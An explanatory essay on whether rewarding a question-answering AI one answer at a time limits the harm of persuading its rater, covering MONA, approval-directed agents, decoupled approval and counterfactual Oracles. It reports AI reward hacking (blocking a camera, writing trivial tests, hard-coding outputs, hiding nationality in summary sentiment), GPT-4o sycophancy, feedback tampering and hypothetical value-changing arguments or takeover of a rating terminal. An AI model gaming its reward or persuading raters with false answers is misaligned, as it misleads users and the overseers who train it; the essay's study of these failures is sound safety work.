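# Does rewarding a question-answering AI one answer at a time limit the harm of persuading its rater?

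## How an AI comes to be rewarded one answer at a time

A question-answering AI, which theorists call an Oracle, acts on the world only by answering people's questions. A chat assistant with no tools is a familiar example. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, present this restriction as a way to confine a system that might be dangerous. But they also point out that people act on the answers, so a system skilled enough with words could still have large effects through its readers.

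One proposal for limiting those effects is to train the system so that each answer earns credit only for the rating it receives, and not for anything that happens later. The system then gets no extra reward for using early answers to win trust that later answers exploit. But a convincing answer still earns extra reward, whether or not it is true. Researchers disagree about how much protection this gives, and their disagreement is hard to follow without first defining some terms.

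The asker is the person who asks the question and may act on the answer. The rater, a person or a model standing in for one, scores the answer, and this score, the approval rating, serves as the reward. It reflects how good the answer seems. The asker and rater are often the same person. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the rewards for an update of its GPT-4o model. In other cases the rater is a paid annotator or a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict human preferences.

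OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop. The model receives a prompt and writes responses, the company scores them, and an update makes higher-scoring responses more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The update changes the model's policy, which is the general way of answering that all its answers share.

In reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward, an episode is the stretch of interaction whose rewards the training objective counts. An episode can run to thousands of actions, but when the rewards come from human ratings, it is usually one prompt and one completed answer, as Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Even in a chat of several turns, many common methods treat everything up to the last question as fixed context and optimise only the final answer, according to *Regressing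 the Relative Future* (2024). Training on ratings is now one stage among several, and developers also train models on longer tasks, so the one-answer episode describes much of current practice but not all of it.

### The two objectives

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, set the two objectives next to each other. In slightly simplified notation they are:

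| Objective | The AI picks the answer a that maximises |
|---|---|
| Per-answer | r(s, a) |
| Long-horizon | r(s, a) + E[γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … + γⁿ r(sₙ, aₙ)] |

The situation s is the question plus any conversation before it, a is the AI's whole answer, and r(s, a) is the rating that answer gets in that situation. The terms with subscripts are later situations and answers, up to the nth and last. E is an average over possible futures, because nobody yet knows what the next questions will be. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much a later rating counts today. When γ is 0, the later terms vanish and the long-horizon objective becomes the per-answer objective, also called the myopic objective.

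The extra terms can change which answer scores higher. Suppose three questions come in a row and γ is 0.9. If ordinary answers are rated 6 each time, the total is 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 = 16.26. Now suppose the first answer instead mainly wins the reader's trust. It is rated only 5 but raises the next two ratings to 9, so the total is 5 + 8.1 + 7.29 = 20.39. The trust-winning answer scores higher under the long-horizon objective, but the ordinary answer scores higher under the per-answer objective, which counts only the first rating, 6 against 5.

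(Practitioners often set γ to 1 when they train on ratings, which looks like the opposite of short-sightedness. As Lambert explains, that setting applies to the pieces of text inside one answer, so that they all count as parts of the same action. No later answer enters the sum.)

Armstrong and O'Rourke had asked for the same restriction in 2017, for one of their two Oracle designs. They argued that if the reward covered many questions, the Oracle might give a series of answers that are each harmless alone but dangerous together. An episode with only one answer can still last a long time. In one of their examples, the Oracle names a stock, people act on the advice for a week, and the Oracle is scored afterward. This is a delayed rating, meaning one given after the asker has acted and seen some of the results. In this report, the rater scores the answer on reading it unless the rating is delayed.

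### Approval-directed agents

The idea of steering an AI by rating its individual actions goes back to December 2014, when the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed it. His essay, available on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes a human overseer named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. In one version, Arthur estimates how good Hugh would say the action is, on a scale from 0 to 1, if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to think.

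Christiano meant this as an alternative to giving an AI a goal. An agent trying to win at chess plays good moves, while Arthur, the AI, plays moves that Hugh, its rater, thinks are good. Arthur can therefore play no better than the weaker of the two can recognise. But Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rates carelessly, Arthur behaves listlessly, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal has reason to pursue it and hide the error.

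How Hugh rates affects which risks Arthur takes, and this bears on persuasion. In the essay's example, Arthur must decide whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, Arthur drives across, because crossing is most likely the best action and a collapse would score no worse than any other wrong choice. Scoring this way rewards confident gambles, so Christiano suggests that Hugh mark down risky behaviour, or punish a wrong crossing far more heavily than needless caution.

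The Hugh of 2014 was mostly hypothetical. He could think for hours about each small decision, with help from computers and assistants and even the benefit of hindsight. In training, a real person reads a real answer, and the answer can influence that person's judgement. In a later essay, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano says he would prefer to train on actual human judgements. One drawback he lists is that the AI's proposals would be optimised so that merely viewing them distorts the viewer's judgement. He adds that some safety researchers consider this a deal-breaker.

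Farquhar and colleagues cite the 2014 proposal and turn a similar idea into a training method. The method optimises only the next rating, but the rater tries to judge how useful the action will be later, and can look years ahead when choosing a score.

### Why a rating rewards persuasion

A rating records how good an answer seems to the person reading it. An answer can earn a high rating because it is good, or because its wording, confidence or choice of facts makes it look better than it is. When the rater can easily check answers, the ones that seem better mostly are better. When the rater cannot, training has no other way to tell which answers are true, and it still makes highly rated answers more likely. Training can reward misleading answers this way even if the AI has no intention to deceive. A true answer with clear reasons may be the most convincing, but when a false answer convinces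 the rater more, training favours the false one.

Suppose a homeowner asks whether a crack in a wall matters. It does, because the foundations are moving, but nobody could be sure of that from the description. Answer A truthfully says that the crack may be harmless but could also point to movement, and recommends having an engineer look. The rater gives it 6 out of 10. Answer B confidently and falsely says that the crack is cosmetic and tells the homeowner to paint over it. The rater gives it 9. B scores higher under the per-answer objective, and it needed no preparation in earlier conversations.

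Answer B is a persuasive false answer, meaning that it is wrong but rated above the true answer to the same question. It raises its rating by convincing the rater within one answer, which is called single-step persuasion. Whether training leads to B depends partly on selection strength, which is how strongly the process favours the top-rated answer. If the model drafts only one answer, it may well be A, but if it drafts a hundred and keeps the one with the highest score, an answer like B has many more chances to appear.

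The scores of 6 and 9 are invented, but raters do tend to score hedged answers lower. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) gave a public reward model questions about capital cities, each paired with an opening phrase such as "I think it's". Plain statements averaged 4.03, emphatically confident ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. The bias against hedging was much smaller in the human judgements used to train such models, where hedging appeared in 5.02% of the texts that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. A three-point gap therefore overstates how much hedging alone would lower answer A's score with a typical annotator. The high score for plain statements fits answer B, which sounds certain simply because it omits the doubt. In a separate experiment by the same team, participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as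 on emphatic ones.

An answer's rating depends on its message as well as its tone. "Paint over it" is welcome advice and cheap to follow. OpenAI concluded from its April 2025 update, which it withdrew within days, that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

### Four meanings of a bound

Rewarding one answer at a time certainly limits something. But "bounding the harm" can refer to four different quantities.

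Rewarding each answer separately limits the objective to the current rating by construction. Farquhar and colleagues describe this limit using control incentives. An AI has a control incentive over a variable if it would score higher by setting that variable directly. Under the per-answer objective, the AI has a control incentive over the current rating but not over later situations or ratings. This matters for reward hacking, which means getting a high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. Reward hacking is multi-step if it needs several actions together and single-step if one action is enough.

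Their simplest multi-step test is a small grid on which an agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice, so blocking the camera is rewarded only through later steps. Working from result files that the team had released, Heath (2026) reports in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that agents trained in the ordinary way hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases, compared with 0% for the short-sighted agents. The result matches the formula's prediction, although the grid is a toy and its approval signal was perfect. The formula covers only what training rewards, so a model could still follow a longer plan that it picked up in some other way.

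Developers may also have reasons to give up this limit. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the GPT-4o problem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. If the reward for today's answer includes next month's satisfaction, the AI can again be rewarded for using one answer to lay the groundwork for later approval.

The reward r(s, a) does not limit how persuasive a single answer can be. Capping the rating at 10 does not cap how much an answer can change the reader's beliefs. Armstrong and O'Rourke treated the length of the objective and the power of the message as separate problems. For the same Oracle, they required both a one-answer reward and a restricted list of permitted answers, in the extreme case just yes and no. Even an Oracle limited to yes and no could tell the homeowner that the crack does not matter.

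Limiting the harm might also mean limiting how many answers share a fault. Each answer is rated separately, but every rating adjusts the same policy. If that policy learns that reassurance about cracks scores well, it may reassure every homeowner who asks, even without a plan connecting the answers.

Most of the harm comes after the rating. The homeowner reads answer B, gives it a 9, then buys paint and never calls the engineer. The per-answer objective doesn't include these later events, so the AI gets no reward for making the wall fail and no penalty if it does.

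People disagree about how much the limit on foresight helps with the other three. Those who find it reassuring argue that persuasion within one answer is shallow and tends to limit itself. In the forum discussion of *MONA*, one defender of the method argued that a person's approval is clearly easier to hack for the end result of a weeks-long task than for a single step. That leaves open how easy it is to hack for a single step. Critics reply that one answer has room for a false argument strong enough to overwhelm the rater, that many separate ratings together shape a policy, and that the asker acts after the scoring is over. Farquhar and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say their method leaves the AI with an incentive to make a human rater think an action will turn out well, and they advise combining it with other safeguards against single-step reward hacking.

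## Why persuasion within one answer might be shallow

Even so, Farquhar and colleagues are fairly confident that an AI that hacks its reward only one step at a time is much less dangerous than one that does so as part of a long plan. Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah, the senior author of *MONA*, have made similar arguments elsewhere. Most of this reasoning concerns agents that act in the world, such as by operating a computer, but much of it also applies to a system that answers questions. It gives four reasons to expect persuasion to be shallow when an AI is rewarded one answer at a time.

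### Four reasons for reassurance

Persuasion often depends on what came before it. A financial adviser who has given a client good small tips for a year can more easily sell that client a large bad investment. The per-answer objective doesn't reward an answer for building trust that later answers could use, so each answer has to persuade with whatever trust the rater already has.

A longer plan also gives an AI more ways to interfere with how people judge it. Early actions can disable a sensor, as in the camera game, or lead to situations so unfamiliar that human experience is a poor guide. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, in its match against the grandmaster Lee Sedol. Top players first thought its 37th move in the second game was a blunder, and only later understood that it was brilliant. Go has an exact reward, so a baffling move that wins is a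 good move. When fallible people give the reward, a baffling plan that scores well might be brilliant or might exploit a gap in their judgement, and they may be unable to tell which. An AI rewarded only for steps that already look good to the rater has no incentive to learn such plans.

The team suggests that one long answer, even a page of text involving hundreds of choices, is easier to judge than several steps of the same total length, because between steps the AI can react to what happens. A salesperson who sees a customer frown can switch arguments, but an AI writing a single answer has to make its whole case before it sees any reaction. Training on many raters can still teach it which arguments usually work.

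One answer also tends to do less than a long series of actions. Farquhar and colleagues point out that designers choose how much a single step covers, and can keep each step small enough to limit the damage. An assistant without tools can't move money or hire a builder. If it is wrong about a crack, one homeowner gets one piece of bad advice. The protection weakens if the answer is a complete plan for running a company.

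Finally, an AI rewarded one answer at a time may have less reason to seek power. Money, influence and freedom from interference help with almost any long-term goal, so an AI rewarded for distant results has reason to acquire them whatever its task is. Researchers call these convergent instrumental subgoals. If the reward stops at the rating, there is no later reward that these gains could help the AI earn. Farquhar and colleagues expect single-step hacking to produce useless behaviour more often than dangerous behaviour, partly for this reason. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers AIs that have come to want whatever their training rewards. It argues that if such an AI wants only the reward for its current task, it may be less likely to collude across tasks, and people can often satisfy it with few resources and without giving up any power.

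Christiano made the same point about an extreme case while discussing his 2014 proposal. AIXI is a theoretical agent that uses unlimited computing power to plan perfectly for reward. A far-sighted AIXI might spend years working towards control of its own reward. Christiano argued that an AIXI looking only one step ahead would try to take over only if it could succeed within that step, which he found much less frightening. He agreed that it would still behave undesirably in some ways.

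### When the answer changes the rater

A critic in the same discussion asked about an argument that would give Hugh an alien set of values once he read it and make him rate Arthur highly. This is an extreme case of single-step persuasion, and a one-step horizon does not prevent it.

Christiano's reply depends on how Hugh gives his ratings. In his example, action X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates action Y 0.1 higher than X. Suppose Hugh would normally give X 0.5 and Y 0.6. A one-step AIXI picks X because it would get 0.7 after doing X and only 0.6 after doing Y. Arthur compares the ratings Hugh would give both actions in the same state of mind, either 0.5 and 0.6 or 0.7 and 0.8, and so picks Y. Christiano's design therefore needs Hugh to rate actions that Arthur did not take.

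Some ordinary training has part of this protection, because the rater reads two answers side by side and picks the better one, and a general lift in mood helps both equally. If the rater instead gives a thumbs-up to a single answer, an answer that puts them in a generous mood gets the full benefit.

The comparison fails, though, if reading X makes Hugh prefer X to Y. Christiano acknowledged that Arthur might then choose X if Arthur thought Hugh was likely enough to end up with that changed preference. He relied more on two other protections: offering Arthur so few actions that a one-step attack was unlikely to be among them, and defining approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened. Both are hard to apply to a system that writes free text, because it can choose any text and, in ordinary training, the rater has to read the answer before scoring it.

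### Small errors in approval

In an exchange with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who had criticised short-sighted training in 2020, Shah argued that mistakes in this kind of training do less damage. He said small errors in specifying a long-term reward can end up rewarding catastrophic outcomes, while small errors in approval are unlikely to.

Shah's example was a boat-racing game in which an AI collected points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. The designers had rewarded points because they usually reflect good racing. The error was small, but the AI searched for the behaviour that best exploited it. Shah argued that a person approving individual actions would not have approved of the circling. A rater can be somewhat wrong about how good each action is and still reject those clearly leading to an absurd result.

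Ngo answered that a rater who wants good long-term results must judge actions by their consequences, and may therefore approve of gaining power when it seems useful. Shah thought the rater would object if they saw an AI trying to take over. They disagreed mainly about whether people can judge an action without predicting its consequences.

Shah also expected the rater, probably with help from other AI systems, to be more capable than the AI in training. If the AI is more capable than its rater, he did not expect short-sighted training to be much better than ordinary training. A rater who understands foundations better than the AI will probably catch the false reassurance about the crack in answer B, but the homeowner who wrote the question won't. Shah's claim is also about catastrophe, so it doesn't cover smaller harms such as a ruined house.

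### Which incentives the objective removes

The main theoretical result in *MONA* makes the argument about trust precise using a causal influence diagram, a drawing of what affects what. Arrows lead from the AI's decision to the things it influences, some of which are marked as rewards that the objective counts. Tom Everitt and co-authors proved in 2021 that, in a diagram with a single decision, an AI has a control incentive over a variable exactly when arrows lead from the decision, through that variable, to a counted reward.

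For ordinary reinforcement learning, Farquhar and colleagues trace this path:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

Here aᵢ is the present action, sⱼ is any later situation and rⱼ is the reward received there. In this diagram the action affects the present situation sᵢ, so for a question-answering AI, sᵢ is easiest to read as what the rater sees, including the answer. The ordinary objective counts every rⱼ, so every situation and reward from the present onwards lies on a path from the action to a counted reward. The AI therefore has a control incentive over all of them.

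Under short-sighted training the arrows stay the same, because today's answer still affects tomorrow's conversation. But the later rewards no longer count. The paths that do reach a counted reward stop at the present one. This gives Theorem 3.1:

| Variable | Control incentive under ordinary training | Control incentive under short-sighted training |
|---|---|---|
| Present situation, sᵢ | Yes | Yes |
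| Present reward, rᵢ | Yes | Yes |
| All later situations | Yes | No |
| All later rewards | Yes | No |

(The paper splits the present reward into an immediate part and the rater's forward-looking approval, and the AI keeps a control incentive over both. When a rater gives a single score for an answer, there is usually no need to separate them.)

Directly after the theorem, the team stresses that the AI still has an incentive to mislead the rater. To see why in the homeowner's case, suppose we add the rater's belief about the crack to the diagram, with one arrow from the answer to the belief and another from the belief to the rating. By the same rule, the AI has a control incentive over what the rater believes. It has none over whether the homeowner later calls an engineer, because that happens after the only reward that counts.

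Removing the incentive for multi-step hacks does not rule them out. In an appendix, the team constructs a small decision problem in which an agent looking one step ahead finishes with a total reward of 91, while an agent looking two steps ahead finishes with −91. The one-step agent's best first move happened to lead to the large total, which it had not planned for. A short-sighted agent could likewise stumble into a multi-step hack if the hack's first move scored well on its own.

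Farquhar and colleagues think that finding a hack by accident is much less dangerous than deliberately searching for one. They also think it is unlikely in practice, because hacks that unfold over a long time are hard to stumble on. Trust may be an exception. A warm and confident answer can get a high rating today and also make the rater readier to believe the next one. The AI doesn't need a reward for the trust itself, because the qualities that produce it are already rewarded.

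### Tests against ordinary training

To see whether the incentives change behaviour, the team trained agents with both methods on the same tasks with the same ratings. The methods differed in whether rewards from later steps also counted towards earlier ones.

In the test-writing experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash solved small Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten test cases, each with an input and the expected output, and then wrote the program. A fixed copy of the model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's score depended mainly on the share of the model's own tests that it passed. The model could therefore write easy tests without lowering its score in the first step, and its program would be more likely to pass them in the second.

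The ordinarily trained agent learned to exploit this. After about 500 training steps, when asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The short-sighted agent used Python's built-in sorting function. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned more reward in training but did worse on thorough tests not used in training. The short-sighted agents had also tried easy tests during training, but had no reason to keep writing them.

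The setting was somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to give it room to improve, and they believe this affected how it learned. But both methods started from the same instructions, so the instructions alone can't explain the difference between the methods.

The same task allowed a single-step hack, in which the program lists the expected outputs of its tests without solving the problem. Farquhar and colleagues report that their agent sometimes did this, and that short-sighted training does nothing to prevent it. A penalty for long programs removed the incentive for this hack. Persuasive false answers have no similar telltale feature to penalize. Answer B, for instance, is shorter than the careful answer A.

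In the camera game, the researchers varied how far ahead the agent looked. They based the approval signal on the calculated choices of an ideal agent that pushes in only one box, and could add random noise to imitate a less reliable overseer. The agent never hacked the reward with a horizon of one step, but did so more often as the horizon grew. Noisier approval made short-sighted agents worse at the task, so agents needed a longer horizon to do it well. The researchers also used the short-sighted method to continue training an agent that already hacked the reward every time. It unlearned the hack in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the proper behaviour. This suggests that the method removes the reward for hacking, and doesn't merely keep the agent from discovering the hack.

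That approval signal was better than any real rater. Heath also tried a learned signal, which is closer to the reward models that stand in for people. Two simple classifiers estimated how likely each move was to be part of intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of a hack, and the difference between the estimates was the reward. In the best run, Heath observed no reward hacking, but the agent behaved as intended in only 11.9% of cases, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval. The run lasted only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most settings only once. An agent that usually fails has few chances to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

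A third experiment simulated loan decisions in which nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision. The agent trained in the ordinary way scored almost perfectly, while the short-sighted agent scored about 70%, the best possible without using nationality.

None of these experiments measured human persuasion, because the ratings came from language models, automatic checks and calculated values. The results show that short-sighted training can stop an agent from using one step to set up a gain in another. They don't show how convincing a false answer can become when there is only one step.

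### Proof and assumption

Farquhar and colleagues have since noted that ordinary training on human ratings of single responses is short-sighted in much the same way as their own method, *MONA*. In that respect, it should be safer than training on the results of long tasks. But current chat assistants trained on ratings can still become sycophantic, meaning that they tell users what they want to hear. Farquhar and colleagues give sycophancy as an example of a single-step hack that *MONA* cannot prevent.

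Farquhar and colleagues prove a claim about incentives. The reassuring conclusion also depends on two claims they label as key assumptions: people can evaluate one action more easily than a long series of actions, and single-step hacks are typically less dangerous than multi-step ones.

In the paper, the team calls the argument about detection pragmatic, and it requires designers to make each step small enough to evaluate accurately. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on the question and the rater as much as on the training method. A rater can check a sum in seconds but can't tell from a short description whether a house is moving. Simple hacks also aren't always the easiest to spot. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), an AI monitor that read a model's written reasoning caught laborious shortcuts but missed simple ones.

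The assumption about danger is more natural for an agent that takes many small steps. In the discussion of *MONA*, Shah imagined an AI booking a restaurant table, with an overseer who carelessly approves a click on the menu. The AI's next action should be to go back, and the overseer, who can see what happened, shouldn't immediately repeat the mistake, so the agent ends up only slightly inefficient. A question-answering AI may not get a next step. After reading that the crack is cosmetic, the homeowner may not ask another question that would give the AI a chance to correct its answer.

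Unlike a click, an answer can also include reasons to rate it highly. Farquhar and colleagues allow an agent to explain why its action is a good idea before the overseer rates it, but note that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. Designers can leave out the explanation when an agent is clicking on links, but a question-answering AI's explanation is often part of the answer, so the rater has to read it to give a score.

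## How strong a false case the search for one answer can find

Training on the per-answer objective still searches for the answer with the highest rating. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^1,200 different strings of 300 words. Almost all are gibberish, but the rest include every 300-word argument that anyone could write with those words, sound or unsound. Much of the skill in question answering can be used within a single answer. Chess is different, and a program that looks only one move ahead plays badly, because it has only a few dozen legal moves to choose from and most of the skill lies in seeing what follows.

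The strength of the false arguments that training can find therefore depends less on the horizon than on how common strong ones are among the answers a model might write, and on how many answers the search tries.

### Dai's objection

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, was the critic who asked Christiano about an argument that would change Hugh's values. He was objecting to a passage of the 2014 essay on Arbital in which Arthur has no definition of approval and must learn it from examples of Hugh's ratings. This version is the closest to how developers train chat assistants. Christiano was less comfortable with it than with the others, but he still believed that Arthur would not try to manipulate the ratings. Dai thought that Arthur would behave much like one-step AIXI and show Hugh the argument to get his immediate approval.

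Dai also asked what counts as one step. Suppose an action cuts Hugh off from the terminal where he enters ratings, and Arthur then spends years gaining access to it and gives himself a perfect score. No rating arrived in between, so Arthur might treat the whole takeover as a single step. A chat assistant without tools can't do this, but a delayed rating creates a similar problem, because whatever the reader does between reading the answer and rating it is part of the episode.

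Christiano replied that showing Hugh the argument has two effects. It changes what Arthur does, and it also changes the person doing the rating. If Arthur can only give an ordinary answer or present the argument, there are four ratings to consider. With invented numbers, they might be:

| | Rating of the ordinary answer | Rating of the value-changing argument |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is now | 0.8 | 0.1 |
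| Hugh after reading the argument | 0.1 | 1.0 |

One-step AIXI compares 0.8 with 1.0, the ratings it would actually receive, and presents the argument. Arthur compares the two options within a row, but he has to guess which row applies. If he assigns probability q to Hugh having read the argument, he expects a rating of 0.8 − 0.7q for the ordinary answer and 0.1 + 0.9q for the argument, so the argument wins once q is above about 0.44. Arthur decides whether Hugh reads the argument, so believing that he will present it can lead him to present it. Christiano said it was hard to know what Arthur would do in practice.

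Comparing within a row works against an action that makes Hugh more generous in general, like X in Christiano's milder example. It can fail against an action that makes him favor that action in particular, as a persuasive false answer does. Answer B makes the homeowner think B is right and the careful answer A is fussy, rather than think better of all answers.

### Making each step smaller

Christiano relied more on two of the protections, one of which was to make each action too small to hold an entire plan for seizing control. This is easy to picture when an action is a click or a keystroke. He added that the problem comes back if people want the AI to propose whole plans, but that it is easier in that form because people can watch a plan unfold and step in. A written answer is more like a whole plan than a click, and the reader may take in all of it before anyone can step in.

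Farquhar and colleagues give a single turn of dialogue as an example of a natural step. They warn that keeping steps small enough to be safe could be a severe constraint for strongly superhuman systems, and nobody knows how small the steps would have to be. An answer of several hundred words has room for a premise, some well-chosen evidence, a reply to the obvious objection and a conclusion. A false argument needs little more, so one answer is a large step for persuasion.

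The low-bandwidth Oracle, which is restricted to a list of answers, applies the idea most literally. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. They also explain why joining short answers into a long one can be unsafe. Suppose messages of up to 5 bits are safe, but a question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs 10 bits. Two Oracles could supply 5 bits each, which is safe if people can check the first half and settle its reward before asking for the second. Otherwise, the two Oracles might together produce a dangerous message.

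A designer could instead ask the rater to score each sentence of an answer separately, and give no sentence credit for the ones after it. The AI would then get no reward for using one sentence to prepare the reader for the next, and training would be less likely to find the kind of long, carefully built argument that worried Dai. But this wouldn't stop answer B. The rater should approve of "Hairline cracks in plaster are common" and "many of them never get worse", because both are true. The false step, "so you can paint over this one", is no longer than the true ones.

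Small pieces also deprive raters of information they need. Dai made this point in 2018 in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, a response to Christiano's later plan for breaking tasks into pieces too small to corrupt the person handling them. Dai compared the problem to translation. Translators use much of their knowledge only when they read a whole sentence in context, and they couldn't write it down as rules for single words. Dai thought people's sense of what is helpful, and of what keeps a user in control, probably works the same way. He could see no size of piece that was small enough to be safe for the person judging it and large enough for them to judge it well. Christiano was less worried. One of Dai's examples was an AI that hacks a bank because it doesn't realise its user would object, and Christiano considered this a failure of competence that a capable system could probably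 avoid.

### Rating an answer as if nobody had read it

Christiano's other main protection was to define approval as the rating Hugh would give if the action had not happened. His essay *In defense of maximization* describes a practical version. Hugh reviews a small fraction of actions before the AI takes them, and the AI chooses every action to score well in case it is reviewed. If a reviewed action would disable the rating terminal, Hugh rates it while the terminal still works.

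The same essay concedes that persuasion may get past this review. The highest-rated proposal might exploit human fallibility, and in an extreme case merely viewing it could compromise the overseer's computer. Reviewing actions in advance works best when a description of an action is different from the action, as when an overseer reads "block the camera" and the camera stays unblocked. When the action is an answer, the rater has to read the persuasive text itself in order to review it.

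*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned Christiano's idea into a training algorithm. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks for a rating of the other, called the query. Training uses only the query's rating.

In Christiano's example, Hugh normally rates X 0.5 and Y 0.6, but carrying out X adds 0.2 to every rating he gives, so ordinary training favours X by 0.7 to 0.6. Suppose the agent currently chooses each action half the time. With decoupling, half of X's ratings come after the agent has carried out X and half after it has carried out Y, so they average (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6. Y's ratings average (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7. Decoupling helps because the bonus now raises both averages by the same 0.1, so training favours Y.

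Uesato and colleagues proved a general version for tampering that adds the same amount, c, to the rating of any query. The average change that training makes to the policy is:

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

Here k is the query, δ(k) is the rating it would get without tampering, and π(k) is the probability that the policy chooses it. ∇log π(k) is the direction in which training would adjust the model to make k more likely. The tampering can be split off as a separate product only because c depends on the action carried out, which the agent drew independently of k. The last factor is zero on average because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so the policy can't make every action more likely at once. The tampering therefore has no effect on the average update.

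The team tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, so an agent could tamper with the feedback by pushing the blocks. An agent trained in the ordinary way tampered in 78% of episodes. A short-sighted agent trained on approval tampered in 18% of episodes without decoupling and 6% with it. An agent whose true reward didn't depend on the blocks also disturbed them in 6% of episodes.

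The short-sighted agents that still tampered are the most relevant to question answering. They moved the blocks only if they came across them on the way to the apples. Uesato and colleagues conclude that a short horizon may be enough by itself to prevent tampering if opportunities to tamper lie far from the path of good behaviour. A question-answering AI has no such distance, because every rated answer goes through the rater's judgement.

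Decoupling could still help a chat assistant. A developer could show a user one answer and ask them to score another answer to the same question, drawn independently. If flattery in the first answer made the user more generous, the second answer's score would rise, and on average that bonus would cancel out. But the user also has to read the answer they score, and that answer can still persuade them to score it more highly. Uesato and colleagues call an action self-aggrandising if it raises the ratings of queries about that same action. Such actions break the assumption behind the proof, which the team considers too strong for many real settings.

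They suspect that decoupling may still work if self-aggrandising actions are rare enough at each stage of training. We can see a possible reason in the table of Hugh's ratings. With decoupling, q becomes the share of the time that the agent actually presents the value-changing argument. While q is below 0.44, most ratings of the argument come from a Hugh who has seen it only as a proposal, so training makes the argument rarer still. For a written answer, though, every rating of the argument comes from someone who has just read it, so training compares 0.8 with 1.0, as one-step AIXI does.

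Farquhar and colleagues found a related failure in their loan experiment, in which one step summarises an application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and the next decides on the loan. In one version, a frozen model, which training no longer changed, made the decisions, and the results served as the approval signal for the summaries. The agent learned to convey nationality through the sentiment of its summaries, and this influenced the decisions even though the frozen model couldn't learn to cooperate.

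Another way to get a rating from someone the answer hasn't influenced is to build a model of that person. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) restates Christiano's idea as having the current human judge each plan, so that a plan to brainwash the human gets a low score. It also describes two obstacles, which it credits to the researcher Abram Demski. The first is that no real person could inspect enough plans, so a learned substitute has to do it, and the substitute may differ from the person. The second is that the person's knowledge and understanding limit the AI. A reward model is one such substitute. Scoring an answer doesn't change the model, but its training data may include ratings from people who were persuaded by similar answers, and training will tend to find the answers it overrates.

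Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual Oracle removes the reader from the scoring altogether. With some small probability, the system hides an answer from everyone, waits to see what happens in the world, and scores the answer automatically against the outcome. If people do get to read the answer, the Oracle's reward is zero. In symbols, the reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer stays hidden and 0 otherwise, o is the number the Oracle predicts and F is the true value. The scoring rule S can be −(F − o)², which on average is highest when o is the Oracle's honest expectation. Persuasion earns nothing, because the only answers that count are ones nobody read.

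To test the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Published forecasts partly fulfilled themselves. For example, a company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6. The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones, as intended, because the network had learned to predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) presents a variant in which the hiding happens only inside the model of the world that the AI plans with.

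This design would remove the reward for answer B, but only by replacing the rater with an automatic system that can score the answer later against a measurement. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tries the treatment when the answer is hidden. For the homeowner, a sensor would have to monitor the wall, perhaps for years. It is hard to see what instrument could score an explanation of why the crack appeared.

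### How much a limited search can find

If people have to rate the answers, developers can still limit how many answers the search compares. Suppose a model drafts n answers independently, a rater scores them all, and the asker gets the one with the highest score. Let p be the share of the model's drafts that are persuasive and false, and assume the worst, which is that these always outscore the others. The chance that one draft is not persuasive and false is 1 − p, and the chance that none of the n drafts is persuasive and false is (1 − p)^n. So:

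P(a persuasive false answer wins) = 1 − (1 − p)^n ≤ np

The simpler limit, np, holds because the chance that at least one of several things happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. If persuasive false answers sometimes lose to true ones, the probability is lower. For three illustrative values of p, the formula gives:

| Drafts compared, n | p = 1 in a billion | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 20 |
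|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.0000016% | 0.16% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001% | 9.5% | Almost 100% |
| 10,000 | 0.001% | 63% | Almost 100% |

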